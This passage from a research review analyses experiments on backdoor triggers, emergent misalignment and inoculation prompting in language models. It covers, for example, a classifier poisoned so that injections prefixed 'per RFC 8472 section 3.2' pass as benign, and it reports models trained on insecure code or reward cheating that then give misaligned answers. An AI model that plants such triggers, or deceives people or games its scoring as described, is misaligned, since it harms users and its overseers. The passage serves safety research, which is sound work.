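| Finance, Gemma | 32.50% | 6.25% | 0.00% |

### Whether ordinary examples made a difference

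In another medical run, Saxena added all 423 available ordinary examples. The three models then gave misaligned answers 0.2% to 0.5% of the time without the trigger and 11.8% to 21.8% of the time with it, about as often as they had with no ordinary examples. Saxena concludes that mixing the two kinds of data "plays no role in creating semantic boundaries".

That conclusion is too strong. The medical models leaked at most 1.0% of the time to begin with, so ordinary examples had almost nothing to improve. Finance is a better test because those models did leak, and according to Saxena's appendix, both finance and sports "benefited substantially" from ordinary examples. A small number may have been enough. The appendix gives the amount as 20%, which would be about 80 examples against 1,156 harmful ones if it means a fifth of the 401 ordinary financial examples available. The results therefore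 support a narrower claim, that ordinary examples are unnecessary when the trigger already confines the behaviour but help when it doesn't. The two-parameter calculation predicts the same thing.

The finance and sports figures are less precise than they look. Saxena describes sampling 50 answers to each of the eight questions, or 400 per condition, but every rate for these two subjects is a multiple of 1.25%, or one in 80, so each rate probably comes from only 80 answers. If so, ordinary examples reduced the three finance models' misaligned answers without the trigger from 29 out of 240 to 7, which is unlikely to be chance. But the Llama finance model gave 17 misaligned answers with the trigger and 11 without, and a gap that large would turn up about one time in five even if the trigger had no effect, so the experiment doesn't clearly show any containment for that model.

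### Why finance leaked more

Saxena contrasts finance, whose ideas run through general knowledge, with extreme sports, whose specific activities and equipment are easier for a model to keep separate. Medicine fits this explanation poorly, because illness, drugs and the body also come up throughout ordinary text, yet the medical models leaked least. Unless overlap is measured before training, the explanation could fit almost any ranking of the three subjects.

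The test questions suggest another explanation. One of the eight, "How do I make a quick buck?", asks for financial advice. A finance model that answers it recklessly has leaked, because the trigger is absent, but it has only done what it was trained to do. If the model always answered this question badly and the other seven well, its overall misalignment rate would be 12.5%, which is more than all of Gemma's leakage and most of Qwen's and Llama's. Rates for individual questions would show whether this happened, but Saxena gives none. There is some evidence against this explanation, because the sports models hardly leaked even though another question comes from a bored user and invites a suggestion of extreme sports about as readily.

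The models' earlier training may partly explain the good medical results. All three had already been trained as well-behaved assistants, on data that included many ordinary questions with harmless answers. That data provided the contrast missing from Saxena's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Saxena trained without a trigger had the same earlier training and still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it might explain why the models trained with a trigger behaved almost perfectly when tested without it. Running the experiment on models that have had only pretraining would show how much the assistant training contributes.

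Saxena also acknowledges that containment could be an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small add-on matrices. Saxena did not try full fine-tuning, which can change a model in more ways.

### Rewording the request, and the duck

Saxena argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning rather than its wording. The evidence is the rewording test on the medical Qwen model, which tried two other versions of the request. One told the model to wrap its entire response between the tags, the other just to use the tags, and each produced about half as many misaligned answers as the original. But all three versions name the same two tags, so a model that had only learned to react to the tags would also respond to all three. The lower rates show that the rest of the wording has some influence, but not that the model responds to its meaning. Saxena also didn't test an unrelated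 request, such as one for bullet points, so the models might respond to any formatting instruction at the end of a prompt.

In a second experiment, Saxena used a more natural phrase, training Qwen on harmful advice with an instruction to begin the response with "it looks like a duck". The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with this phrase, 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", 17.5% with "it walks like a duck" and 15.0% with "it's probably a duck". The rate was near zero without any such phrase.

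Saxena takes the higher rate for "quacks" as a sign that the model has generalised to a wider space of duck phrases. But the rates look like counts out of 80, and the difference between 14 and 19 misaligned answers could easily be chance. Every variant also contains the word "duck". A fairer test would separate the word from its meaning by comparing "it looks like a mallard" with "duck under the table".

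In both experiments, the model must write the tag or the phrase at the start of its answer, so the misalignment might depend on what the model has just written and not on the request. Researchers could check this by starting the answer with a tag when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

Saxena says that ordinary backdoors are much more brittle than this and that changing one character can disable them, but some tolerate small changes. The Gaperon model still switched to French when its three Latin words appeared in a different order, even though the words had no meaning that could have linked them to French. Tolerance of small changes is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its trigger.

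### A phrase that makes a model agree with wrong guesses

The small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, with about 360 million parameters, learned a more ordinary fault than malice. It answers questions about capital cities, which often include a guess from the user. In 12.5% of the training prompts, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came first and the target answer agreed with the user's wrong guess. Other prompts began with near-miss phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", and their target answers were correct.

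The test used 96 prompts with the trigger and 96 without, on facts that were not in the training data. The model followed the wrong guess almost every time when the trigger was present, while its accuracy stayed at its usual level of about 88% when the trigger was absent. Nothing in the data explained the trigger phrase, so this is a clear case of unexplained examples confining what a model learns.

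The paper reports some of the strongest contrast in this literature, but the result doesn't establish where the boundary lies. The paper gives no rate of agreement after the near-miss phrases, even though the model trained on them. It also doesn't show how broad the learned behaviour is. Agreeing with a guess about a capital city means repeating the city the user has just named, so the model may have learned to copy a word rather than to defer to people. Telling the two apart would require testing the phrase with questions on other subjects, and with opinions that the model can't endorse just by repeating a name.

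### Forty-two prefixes around one trigger

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a boundary. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to label prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to make a model disregard its instructions. It trained on 546 correctly labelled prompts and a few injections that opened with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" but were labelled "benign". RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards. With 25 of these mislabelled examples, the model labelled every triggered injection benign, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

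Lelle then tested 42 prefixes in ten categories, including the trained phrase itself. Lelle expected the model to have learned a general pattern, such as "any technical authority followed by a section number", because this seemed easier to store than one exact phrase. The table shows how often injections passed as benign after each kind of prefix, both for this model and for two Llama models with 1 billion parameters that were trained on the same kind of data.

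| Prefix before the injection | Qwen | Two Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 100% | 90–97% |
| The trained phrase with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 69–74% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 22–27% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 23–27% |
| Other technical authorities with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
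| Other technical authorities without one | 16% | 54–59% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 45–48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |
| Plain claims of authority | 1% | 1–8% |

Qwen had learned a narrower rule than Lelle expected. It responded to nearly any RFC citation but rarely to "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", which has the same structure. The section number mattered very little.

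Llama learned a different rule, responding mainly to prefixes that began with the token "per". When Lelle sorted the prefixes by their first letters, those starting with "per" triggered the behaviour 84% to 90% of the time on average, and the rest 6% to 10%. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 85% to 90% of the time, because Llama's tokeniser splits off "per" as the first token of "perfunctory". The trained phrase in capitals begins with a different token and worked only 5% to 8% of the time. A third Llama model learned the trigger poorly and responded to the trained phrase no more than 30% of the time.

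Every triggered example contained both "per" and "RFC", so the data didn't favour either as the trigger. The same examples produced one model that responds to "RFC", a rare technical abbreviation, and another that responds to "per", a very common English word. Lelle can't explain the difference. This is a problem for any developer who hopes to predict a boundary by reading the training examples.

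The range of phrases that triggered the behaviour also widened as training made the behaviour stronger. With 20 mislabelled examples, Qwen's success rate was 53% for the trained phrase and 26% for other RFC citations. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first comes close to memorising the phrase and later reorganises around the more compact feature "RFC".

The log-odds from the two-parameter calculation allow a simpler reading, in which every prefix starts at −5 and training raises a similar prefix by a fixed fraction of the amount it raises the trained phrase. Based on the results with 20 examples, this fraction is 77% for other RFC citations and 36% for other authorities with a section number. If five more examples take the trained phrase to +5, a success rate of about 99%, the same fractions predict success rates of 94% and 19%. Lelle measured 92% and 20%.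 The close match is weak evidence because the starting and finishing values are assumptions. Still, the calculation shows that a boundary can widen just because the behaviour has become stronger, without any change in which trigger the model has learned.

Lelle also tried a trigger made mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Three Qwen models responded to it 67% to 90% of the time and almost never responded to prefixes from the other categories. In one model, the rate was 82% with the original phrase and 78% after either replacing "authorized" with "approved" or changing the last letter of the code. Putting the phrase in capitals roughly halved the rate. The model seems to have learned a combination of several words rather than a single one.

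These experiments partly address the doubt about LoRA. When Lelle halved the size of the trained matrices, 25 examples of the RFC trigger produced a success rate of only 52.8%, although ordinary accuracy did not fall. Smaller matrices apparently made the trigger harder to learn, which doesn't support the idea that low-rank training makes triggers work unusually well. But this result concerns how reliably the trigger works, so it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would cause more leakage.

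A classifier with two labels is very different from an assistant. The trigger can only change one label, so the classifier can't show breadth. The models used to test the boundary are also all small, and a larger model may represent the meaning of a citation more strongly and learn a different boundary. Lelle did train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which learned the RFC trigger from fewer examples.

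### Why a string and a phrase can have different boundaries

A trained behaviour tends to appear on new inputs that activate the same internal features as the training examples. An arbitrary string such as "xq7 vdd" activates few features beyond those for its characters and their order. The model could learn to respond to all or part of the string, but it has no related concept to extend the behaviour to. Ordinary users are also very unlikely to type anything like it.

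A model can interpret a meaningful phrase in more ways than a meaningless string. "Per RFC 8472 section 3.2" is a sequence of tokens, but it is also an RFC citation, a technical citation and an appeal to authority. If the phrase never varies in training, all of these descriptions fit the examples equally well, and which prompts trigger the behaviour depends on which description is most salient to the model. The behaviour can spread to synonyms and paraphrases if the model learns the meaning, or to unrelated sentences if it learns a single word that they happen to contain. The second kind of error is more likely for phrases than for strings, because everyday prompts often contain words like "per".

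Meaningful phrases also carry associations from earlier training. A claim to have an administrator's permission may already make a model respond more cautiously, and Lelle mentions this as one possible reason the "system override" trigger worked less reliably. That trigger was also twice as long as the RFC trigger and contained no single rare word, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A cleaner comparison would teach the same behaviour separately with a meaningful phrase and a nonsense string of the same length, then test inputs that share the trigger's meaning, its tokens or neither.

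A real safety exception must not only keep the behaviour rare without the trigger but also apply according to what a prompt means. If a developer wants a model to speak more frankly with doctors, the exception should cover both "I'm a physician" and "I work on a hospital ward". A model that had learned this exception the way Qwen learned the RFC trigger would rarely apply it where it shouldn't, but it would still fail because it would miss most of the cases the developer had in mind.

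### Safe behaviour tied to a secret prompt

Some researchers have used triggers to produce desirable behaviour. An early example is the defence that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*. Companies that host language models often let customers fine-tune them, and a customer can undo a model's safety training with a small set of harmful examples. In one test, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples raised the share of harmful questions it failed to refuse from 3.27% to 94.91%.

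The researchers added 11 examples of harmful questions with safe answers to the customer's data, and placed the same secret string of 150 random tokens before each one. The company would insert this string before every user's prompt once the model was in service. With the string, the model failed to refuse 3.64% of harmful questions, about the same as before the attack. When the researchers added the same 11 examples without a string, the model failed to refuse 34.91%.

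They also tested what happened when they trained with the string and then left it out. The model failed to refuse 26.18% of harmful questions, far below 94.91%. About three quarters of the improvement remained, so the safe behaviour was largely not confined to prompts with the string. This is good for the company, but it is a failure of containment. It is also surprising, because the customer's 100 harmful examples had no string and should have worked as contrast examples, teaching the model to comply when the string was missing.

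This may be because Llama-2-7B-Chat had refused harmful questions before the attack, so a few safety examples could have restored its general habit of refusing instead of teaching it to refuse only when the string was present. The choice of examples may also have contributed. The 11 questions came from the test benchmark, one from each category, so the model could have treated the kind of question as a cue for refusing. The defence was weaker when a language model wrote the safety examples instead, at 20.73% with the string in place.

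The safe answers also included some explanation. The one Wang and colleagues print declines to supply a nasty insult and explains that insults are disrespectful and that people deserve kindness. That is a reason for refusing, but nothing in the data explains why refusing is linked to the string. The experiment had no version without the explanations, so it doesn't show whether they contributed to the spread.

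Random tokens worked better than meaningful text as the secret prompt. When the secret prompt was Llama 2's standard system prompt or a passage about being helpful and harmless written by GPT-4, the model failed to refuse 7.64% and 7.27% of harmful questions, about twice the rate with random tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that a random string is easier for the model to pick up because it is an outlier among the texts the model normally sees. In the two-parameter calculation, this corresponds to higher salience. A meaningful prompt about helpfulness also resembles the system prompt in the customer's harmful examples, which described a helpful assistant, and this would make it harder for the model to tell the two kinds of example apart. The comparison covers only tests with the secret prompt present, so we can't use it to judge which kind of prompt leaks less.

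The models in that study are now old, but the approach has spread. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists several later uses. In SudoLM, a key gives authorised users access to knowledge that the model withholds from everyone else. Password-locked models hide certain capabilities until the prompt contains a password, and Identity Lock makes a fine-tuned model respond only to a "wake word".

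*Backdoor4Good* is a benchmark of desirable triggered behaviours: refusing unsafe requests, adopting a style, identifying the model's maker and controlling access. The training data combine ordinary prompts and their usual responses with copies of prompts that have a trigger added and the new behaviour as the response. The training thus explicitly aims to confine the new behaviour to prompts with the trigger, and the ordinary prompts serve as contrast examples. Li and colleagues report that the method gives a high degree of control over four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, resists tampering and preserves performance on ordinary tasks. This last result is a limited check on the concern raised in the constitution, because a model can keep its score on ordinary tasks while its wider character changes.

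The access-control task resembles Anthropic's example about professional help. By default, the model answers medical questions with a disclaimer and a referral to a professional. When the operator of the service puts a particular marker in the system prompt, the model gives the fuller answer reserved for authorised users. Unlike in Anthropic's example, the operator decides who should receive such answers, and the model only has to detect an exact string.

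## Experiments in which a training instruction becomes the trigger

Researchers designed the marker in *Backdoor4Good* to be a trigger. A trigger can also form as a side effect of inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model with an instruction that requests or excuses an unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction. If the method works, the model shows the behaviour mainly when the instruction is present, which makes the instruction a trigger.

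In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried the method on two harmless behaviours. They took short maths questions in English and rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals, even in general conversation.

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the capitals in the training answers but not the Spanish. The developer leaves the questions and answers unchanged, but adds "You always speak in Spanish" to the system prompt (text that sets up the model before the user's message) of every training example. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the sentence. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained this way answered general questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction was "You always capitalize your responses", the model answered in Spanish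 and almost never used capitals.

Both models learned from the same answers, so the difference in instructions must explain which habit carried over. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 less likely to use capitals, so the separation wasn't perfect. This didn't happen with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, cheating on how a task is scored, and odd tastes in art and music. Training on any of these datasets normally makes GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. When the models were trained with the instruction and tested with a normal prompt, the misalignment almost disappeared, but they kept the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction held back only the broad misalignment because it describes malice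 in general and not the narrow task.

Some misalignment remained, though it was very rare. In the title of the conference version of *Inoculation Prompting*, the researchers replaced the claim that the method can "suppress" traits with the claim that it can "reduce" them.

### An instruction that is also a reason

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gives the model a crude reason for the insecure code, so these results don't show what unexplained examples can do. A supporter of explanations could even cite the results as evidence, since one explanatory sentence confined the misalignment that the same examples would otherwise have caused more broadly.

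Results from Tan and colleagues seem to favour this reading. They compared four instructions on the insecure code. The one about malice worked, and so did a more specific one that said the model's code often has a subtle error. A meaningless string did not work, and neither did a placebo worded much like the specific instruction but saying only that users often ask for code. If any fixed text could serve as the trigger, these two should also have worked.

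Another test used 6,000 examples of insecure code with a planted trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The trigger largely stopped working later if the training instruction was that the assistant is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token, even though the instruction didn't name the token. An instruction that mentioned malice but no trigger was much less effective. So the instruction has to describe fairly accurately what the model is about to learn.

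Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising to the model. If the model already expects to write Spanish, training on Spanish answers puts less pressure on it to change in general. This would be true whether the instruction gave a good reason for writing Spanish or only described the behaviour.

The two-parameter calculation can represent this idea. Without an instruction requesting the behaviour, training had to raise the log-odds from −5 to +3, and with a trigger of salience 1, the behaviour ended up on 27% of inputs without the trigger. Suppose an equally salient instruction raises the untrained model's log-odds to +1. Training then has to add only 2, half of which goes into the general tendency, and the final rate without the instruction is 1.8%. An irrelevant sentence doesn't raise the log-odds before training, but if its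 salience is 3, the final rate without it is 1.5%. A developer who measured only these final rates couldn't tell whether the instruction's meaning had mattered.

An experiment with invented names comes closer to separating expectation from justification. Tan and colleagues first trained the small Qwen model to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob", in capitals after "You are Alice" and normally after a standard prompt. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of the two names in the system prompt. "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, judging by the probabilities the model gave to sample responses. "You are Alice" limited the spread of capitals less well than an explicit instruction to use capitals.

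The model learned to associate Bob with Spanish from examples that didn't explain why he speaks it, and his name then worked as an inoculation. This is good evidence that an inoculation prompt doesn't need to give a reason, although the weaker result for Alice shows that a learned association isn't always enough.

Expectation may not be the full explanation either. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports how strongly inoculation prompts bring out the unwanted behaviour before any fine-tuning. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the prompts often produced neither the narrow bad behaviour nor the broad kind, perhaps because the untrained model refuses harmful requests. The researchers had to write ten rewordings of one prompt to find a stronger version, which told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". If a prompt that barely changes the untrained model's behaviour can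 still confine misalignment, it must work in some other way, possibly just by being present in every training example.

### Sentences that explain nothing

Replications of seven inoculation experiments, published in February 2026, provide a control for this. The researchers replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence before every training example. One sentence said which direction Venus spins, another gave a fact about bismuth, and others gave the model an unrelated identity, such as a perfume designer in New York. Before training, the researchers checked that these sentences didn't bring out the behaviours to be trained. If removing such a sentence after training makes a behaviour rarer, a rationale can't be the cause.

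Most of the experiments involved one trait that the researchers wanted to keep and one they wanted to suppress. In the experiments on bad medical advice and insecure code, they wanted to keep the narrow behaviour itself and suppress emergent misalignment. They also tested inoculation prompts reworded in thousands of ways, which keeps the meaning but removes most of the fixed text that could act as a trigger.

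| Training data | Effect of a fixed irrelevant sentence | Effect of rewording the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong suppression of some traits | Wanted trait mostly returned, unwanted trait rose little or not at all |
| Spanish and capitals | No suppression, and both traits spread more | Both traits returned |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate suppression | Narrow behaviour mostly returned, misalignment only slightly reduced |
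| Insecure code | Moderate suppression | Reduction in misalignment disappeared |
| Cheating on how a task is scored | Moderate suppression | Most of the reduction in misalignment disappeared |
| Persuasive arguments from an online forum | Moderate suppression | Inconclusive |
| Programming problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The clearest success came from the pairs of styles, with about 10,000 training examples. Models trained with irrelevant sentences showed neither trait when the researchers tested them without a prefix. The suppression also grew with the size of the dataset. In the experiments with insecure code and with cheating, misalignment fell even when the researchers trained with one bland system prompt and tested with another.

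The effect depended on the sentence. For bad medical advice, telling the model that it was a chess player partly suppressed the broad misalignment but not the bad advice. For insecure code, only one irrelevant sentence had a significant effect. The broad misalignment may be easier to suppress because it is a side effect that has to carry over to unfamiliar questions, while the researchers measured the narrow behaviour on questions like those in training.

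The Spanish experiment is a counterexample. The irrelevant sentences made both Spanish and capitals appear more often in general conversation. On maths questions like those in the training data, both traits were close to their maximum regardless of which sentence was used. The two-parameter calculation can't produce the increase in general conversation, because in it a trigger can only reduce how much the general tendency changes. The replications don't explain the increase.

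Rewording weakened inoculation most in the experiments on insecure code and cheating, where much of the method's apparent success seems to have come from fixed text. But rewording may also weaken an inoculation prompt in other ways, for example by making the model slower to link the instruction to the behaviour. The researchers couldn't say how much of the change came from each cause. They also don't think that the irrelevant sentences explain all of inoculation. They think that when the method works well, it does so mostly by suppressing the unwanted trait more than the wanted one.

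With insecure code, the prompt about malice failed in the replication, while a prompt that directly asked for insecure code worked. The second prompt may have worked because it described the whole behaviour in the training data, leaving the model almost nothing to learn. If so, it prevented learning rather than confining what the model learned.

Each point in these results comes from a single training run on a fairly weak model. Results can vary greatly between runs, so no single row of the table is strong evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, because a sentence that explained nothing suppressed the behaviour somewhat in five of the seven experiments. Tan's meaningless string had no such effect on GPT-4.1, which may be due to the model, the text or chance. Bare examples with a fixed piece of text can therefore confine a behaviour without contrast examples, as they did with Saxena's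 tags, but not reliably.

### Harmless prompts that bring misalignment back

A model that behaves well under a normal prompt may still misbehave under prompts that nobody expected to matter. Tan and colleagues noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. This surprised them, since the prompt describes the opposite of what the model had learned to do.

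Dubiński and colleagues tested this boundary more widely by fine-tuning eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the system prompt, then asking the usual eight questions under several other system prompts. The copies gave misaligned answers even after harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Their misalignment rates reached 31% and were especially high after a prompt that encouraged the model to be politically incorrect. The same harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code, so the misalignment must have come from the training on insecure code.

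These prompts have very little in common with the training instruction, except that they are also short statements about what sort of assistant the model is. A developer who read the training data would have little reason to expect "truth-seeking" to be a trigger.

In their second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used the Hitler persona, which a model had learned to adopt when a prompt asked for answers inside a pair of format tags. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With the format tags present, they then asked each copy for its name 1,000 times under each system prompt.

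Without a system prompt, models trained in the original way named Hitler 31% of the time. When tested the same way, four of the ten new copies trained with the added instruction never named Hitler, and three did so in at most 1% of answers. The researchers counted one of the ten as a failure and left it out of the remaining analysis. When they put the training instruction back at test time, the other nine named Hitler almost every time, so the persona appeared much more often than it had after the original training.

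The persona also returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!", under "Never adopt any unexpected characters" and under apparently unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the instruction. The results varied widely between copies, which had the same training data and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. With the prompt about being funny, some copies never named Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Even a developer who knew the data exactly and had tested one copy thoroughly could not have predicted how another would respond to this prompt.

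The models showed no unusual behaviour without the format tags. They had learned a two-part trigger that depended strictly on the tags and only loosely on the instruction. Broad misalignment followed the persona less closely. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the training instruction, compared with 11% for models trained without the instruction.

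A different instruction, to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century might have done, confined the persona much more tightly. No copy named Hitler without a system prompt, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to this instruction. The second instruction may work better because it describes the training answers more specifically, whereas "unexpected character" could apply to almost any role. It is also longer, and it ties the behaviour to personal questions, while the first ties it to roleplaying. Two instructions are too few to show which of these differences matters, and Dubiński and colleagues present the results as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

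They also cite an experiment in which Joseph Bejjani trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment in normal use were also the strongest triggers when he reused them at test time, and the correlation was near-perfect. This fits the two-parameter calculation if the prompts differ in salience, because a more salient prompt takes a larger share of the change. The correlation also means that a low rate of misalignment under normal prompts could indicate a strong trigger.

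### An invented token with a written explanation

If instructions leak because their words have other uses, a trigger with no previous meaning might work better. O'Brien, Young and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and taught the model the token's meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

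The midtraining data included 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems in a "quarantine" mode, which the new token marked. The documents described systems that gave dangerous advice, deceived people or helped malicious users in this mode but behaved well outside it. They also explained that the mode helps researchers study unsafe behaviour, so the model had a detailed rationale before it saw any harmful training examples. The researchers next trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that didn't mention the token, and then on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that used the token to place the model in quarantine mode.

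Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misaligned answers on six broader tests 17% of the time on average. A control model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but never given the documents scored 49% and 41%. The documents clearly reduced misalignment in the token's absence, but a good deal remained.

The researchers then changed one phrase in the test prompt. None of the prompts in the table contains the invented token.

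| System prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts gave misalignment rates of either 0% or 2%. The words "quarantine mode" therefore brought misalignment back to about the level of the control model that had never read the documents. Giving the token a meaning seems to have connected it to ordinary words with similar meanings. A token with no meaning would avoid this, but the control suggests it might not contain the misalignment at all.

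The result of that control conflicts with the results for irrelevant sentences. Every example's prompt contained the tag, written with existing tokens and left unexplained, yet the model was no less misaligned than one trained with no system prompt. This may be because O'Brien and colleagues varied the wording around the tag, which left less fixed text for the model to use. But they also used a much larger model and different data, which could also explain the difference.

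Other controls tested how much the content of the documents mattered. In one set, the quarantine mode made an AI relate every question to baking; in another, it made the AI talk about the Golden Gate Bridge; in a third, it did not change the AI's behaviour. None of these documents excused harmful advice, but they still reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points on average and broader misalignment by about 13, compared with about 32 and 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. On these figures, roughly two thirds of the reduction in broader misalignment, but less than a third of the reduction in risky advice, occurred without a relevant excuse. Learning that the token marks a special context may account for much of this.

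The excuse mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own responses instead of copying examples. O'Brien and colleagues rewarded the model for dangerous advice while the system prompt put it in quarantine mode. Documents covering all three kinds of unsafe behaviour kept misalignment outside the mode close to zero in every run. Documents on baking, the bridge or unchanged behaviour did not contain the misalignment, and even ordinary inoculation prompts failed in at least one run.

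In a second version, the model also earned rewards for obeying detailed formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks. Adding such rules to the test questions raised misalignment, even without the token. The model had partly learned an unintended trigger from the formatting rules that appeared alongside the harmful advice. Replacing the token with English synonyms, or telling the model that it was not in the mode, also often brought the behaviour back, although runs varied widely.

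The approach didn't outperform ordinary inoculation prompting. When trained with 64 paraphrases of a prompt asking for dangerous advice, the model gave less risky advice at test time than when trained with the token, and its broader misalignment was similar. The documents also had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and increasing them from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made containment worse in the 120-billion-parameter model. The failure may be due more to this way of teaching the explanation than to explanations in general. Still, it shows that a model can learn a different boundary from the one its developer intended, even when the developer describes that boundary at great length.

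### Finding triggers from the model's internal state

It is hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will bring a behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's internal activations predict this better. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, always with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They then asked the usual eight questions under 18 system prompts, including requests for bad advice, descriptions of professions and ordinary instructions to be helpful.

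In the smaller model, the misalignment rate was 1.2% with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction. To predict the rates for all 18 prompts, the researchers recorded the fine-tuned model's activations at the last token before its answer and measured their cosine similarity to the average activations on the training examples. For comparison, they used a separate language model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to the training instruction.

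They scored the predictions with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the prompts matches the actual order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For misalignment, predictions from activation similarity scored 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, while predictions from text similarity scored 0.67 and 0.51.

The gap was much wider in a second test, based on the experiment with capital letters. The training instruction was "You always capitalize your responses", and the 20 test prompts included "Do not write in uppercase" and a request to speak like a town crier. Activation similarity scored 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity scored −0.24 and −0.19. Text similarity probably did badly because a prompt against capitals closely resembles the training instruction, while the town crier request resembles it little but suggests shouting.

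These results are correlations, so they don't show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return. The researchers also predicted the raw rate of misbehaviour. Some prompts, such as "You give bad advice", are direct requests for harm, so part of the correlation may reflect those requests instead of what the model learned to associate with the training instruction. Subtracting the untrained model's rate on each prompt would give a fairer measure of leakage.

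Even so, the method could help a developer search for unintended triggers, because it can rank thousands of candidate prompts without generating and grading answers to each one. Its main limitation is that it needs the fine-tuned model's activations, so the developer can use it to inspect a boundary after training but not to choose one beforehand. It also can't find a trigger that isn't among the candidates.

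### Using examples to mark the boundary

In standard inoculation prompting, every training example contains the instruction, so the model never sees how it should behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, addressed this weakness with a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They gave these examples varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait, and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. Clean examples made up 5% of the dataset, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

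They tried this on six pairs of traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and three runs for each condition. The unwanted trait leaked less than with standard inoculation in all six, and the average reduction extended to kinds of prompt absent from training. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three experiments with harmful advice. Repeating the same clean examples just as often, but with the inoculation prompt attached, helped less. The improvement therefore came partly from showing normal behaviour without the instruction, as contrast examples do.

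The boundary still left the unwanted trait available to anyone who asked for it. To restrict it further, Dymkiewicz and colleagues changed the inoculation prompt to say that it applied only when a particular password was present. Examples with the unwanted trait contained the correct password. Some clean examples were near misses, containing the inoculation prompt with a wrong password or none.

The researchers then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the correct one. In every experiment, even the most effective of these produced much less of the unwanted trait than the correct password. The correct password under a normal system prompt, or the inoculation prompt without a password, also had much weaker effects on average. This is the best evidence among the inoculation experiments that developers can set a boundary in advance. The training prompt stated the condition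 but not the reason for it, and the near-miss examples showed its limits. The researchers did not run an automated search for other prompts that might elicit the trait without the correct password.

The inoculation experiments support the counterargument more strongly on containment than on predictable boundaries. Irrelevant sentences sometimes confined a behaviour without giving any reason for it, so the strong claim that only rationales can do this is hard to maintain. But a behaviour that is rare under normal prompts can still return when the model is asked to be truthful or funny, and the long explanation in the quarantine documents didn't prevent this kind of leak. Near-miss examples worked well for a password, where wrong versions are easy to write. They would be harder to write for the constitution's exception about professional help, because a developer would first have to work out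 which features of a conversation the model might mistake for a sign that the advice wouldn't help.

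## Which features of the training data keep a behaviour narrow

The password experiment by Dymkiewicz and colleagues combined a stated condition, clean examples and wrong passwords, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Other experiments come closer to varying one feature at a time. Some features mainly affect leakage, while others affect the boundary or breadth of what the model learns.

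### Ordinary examples

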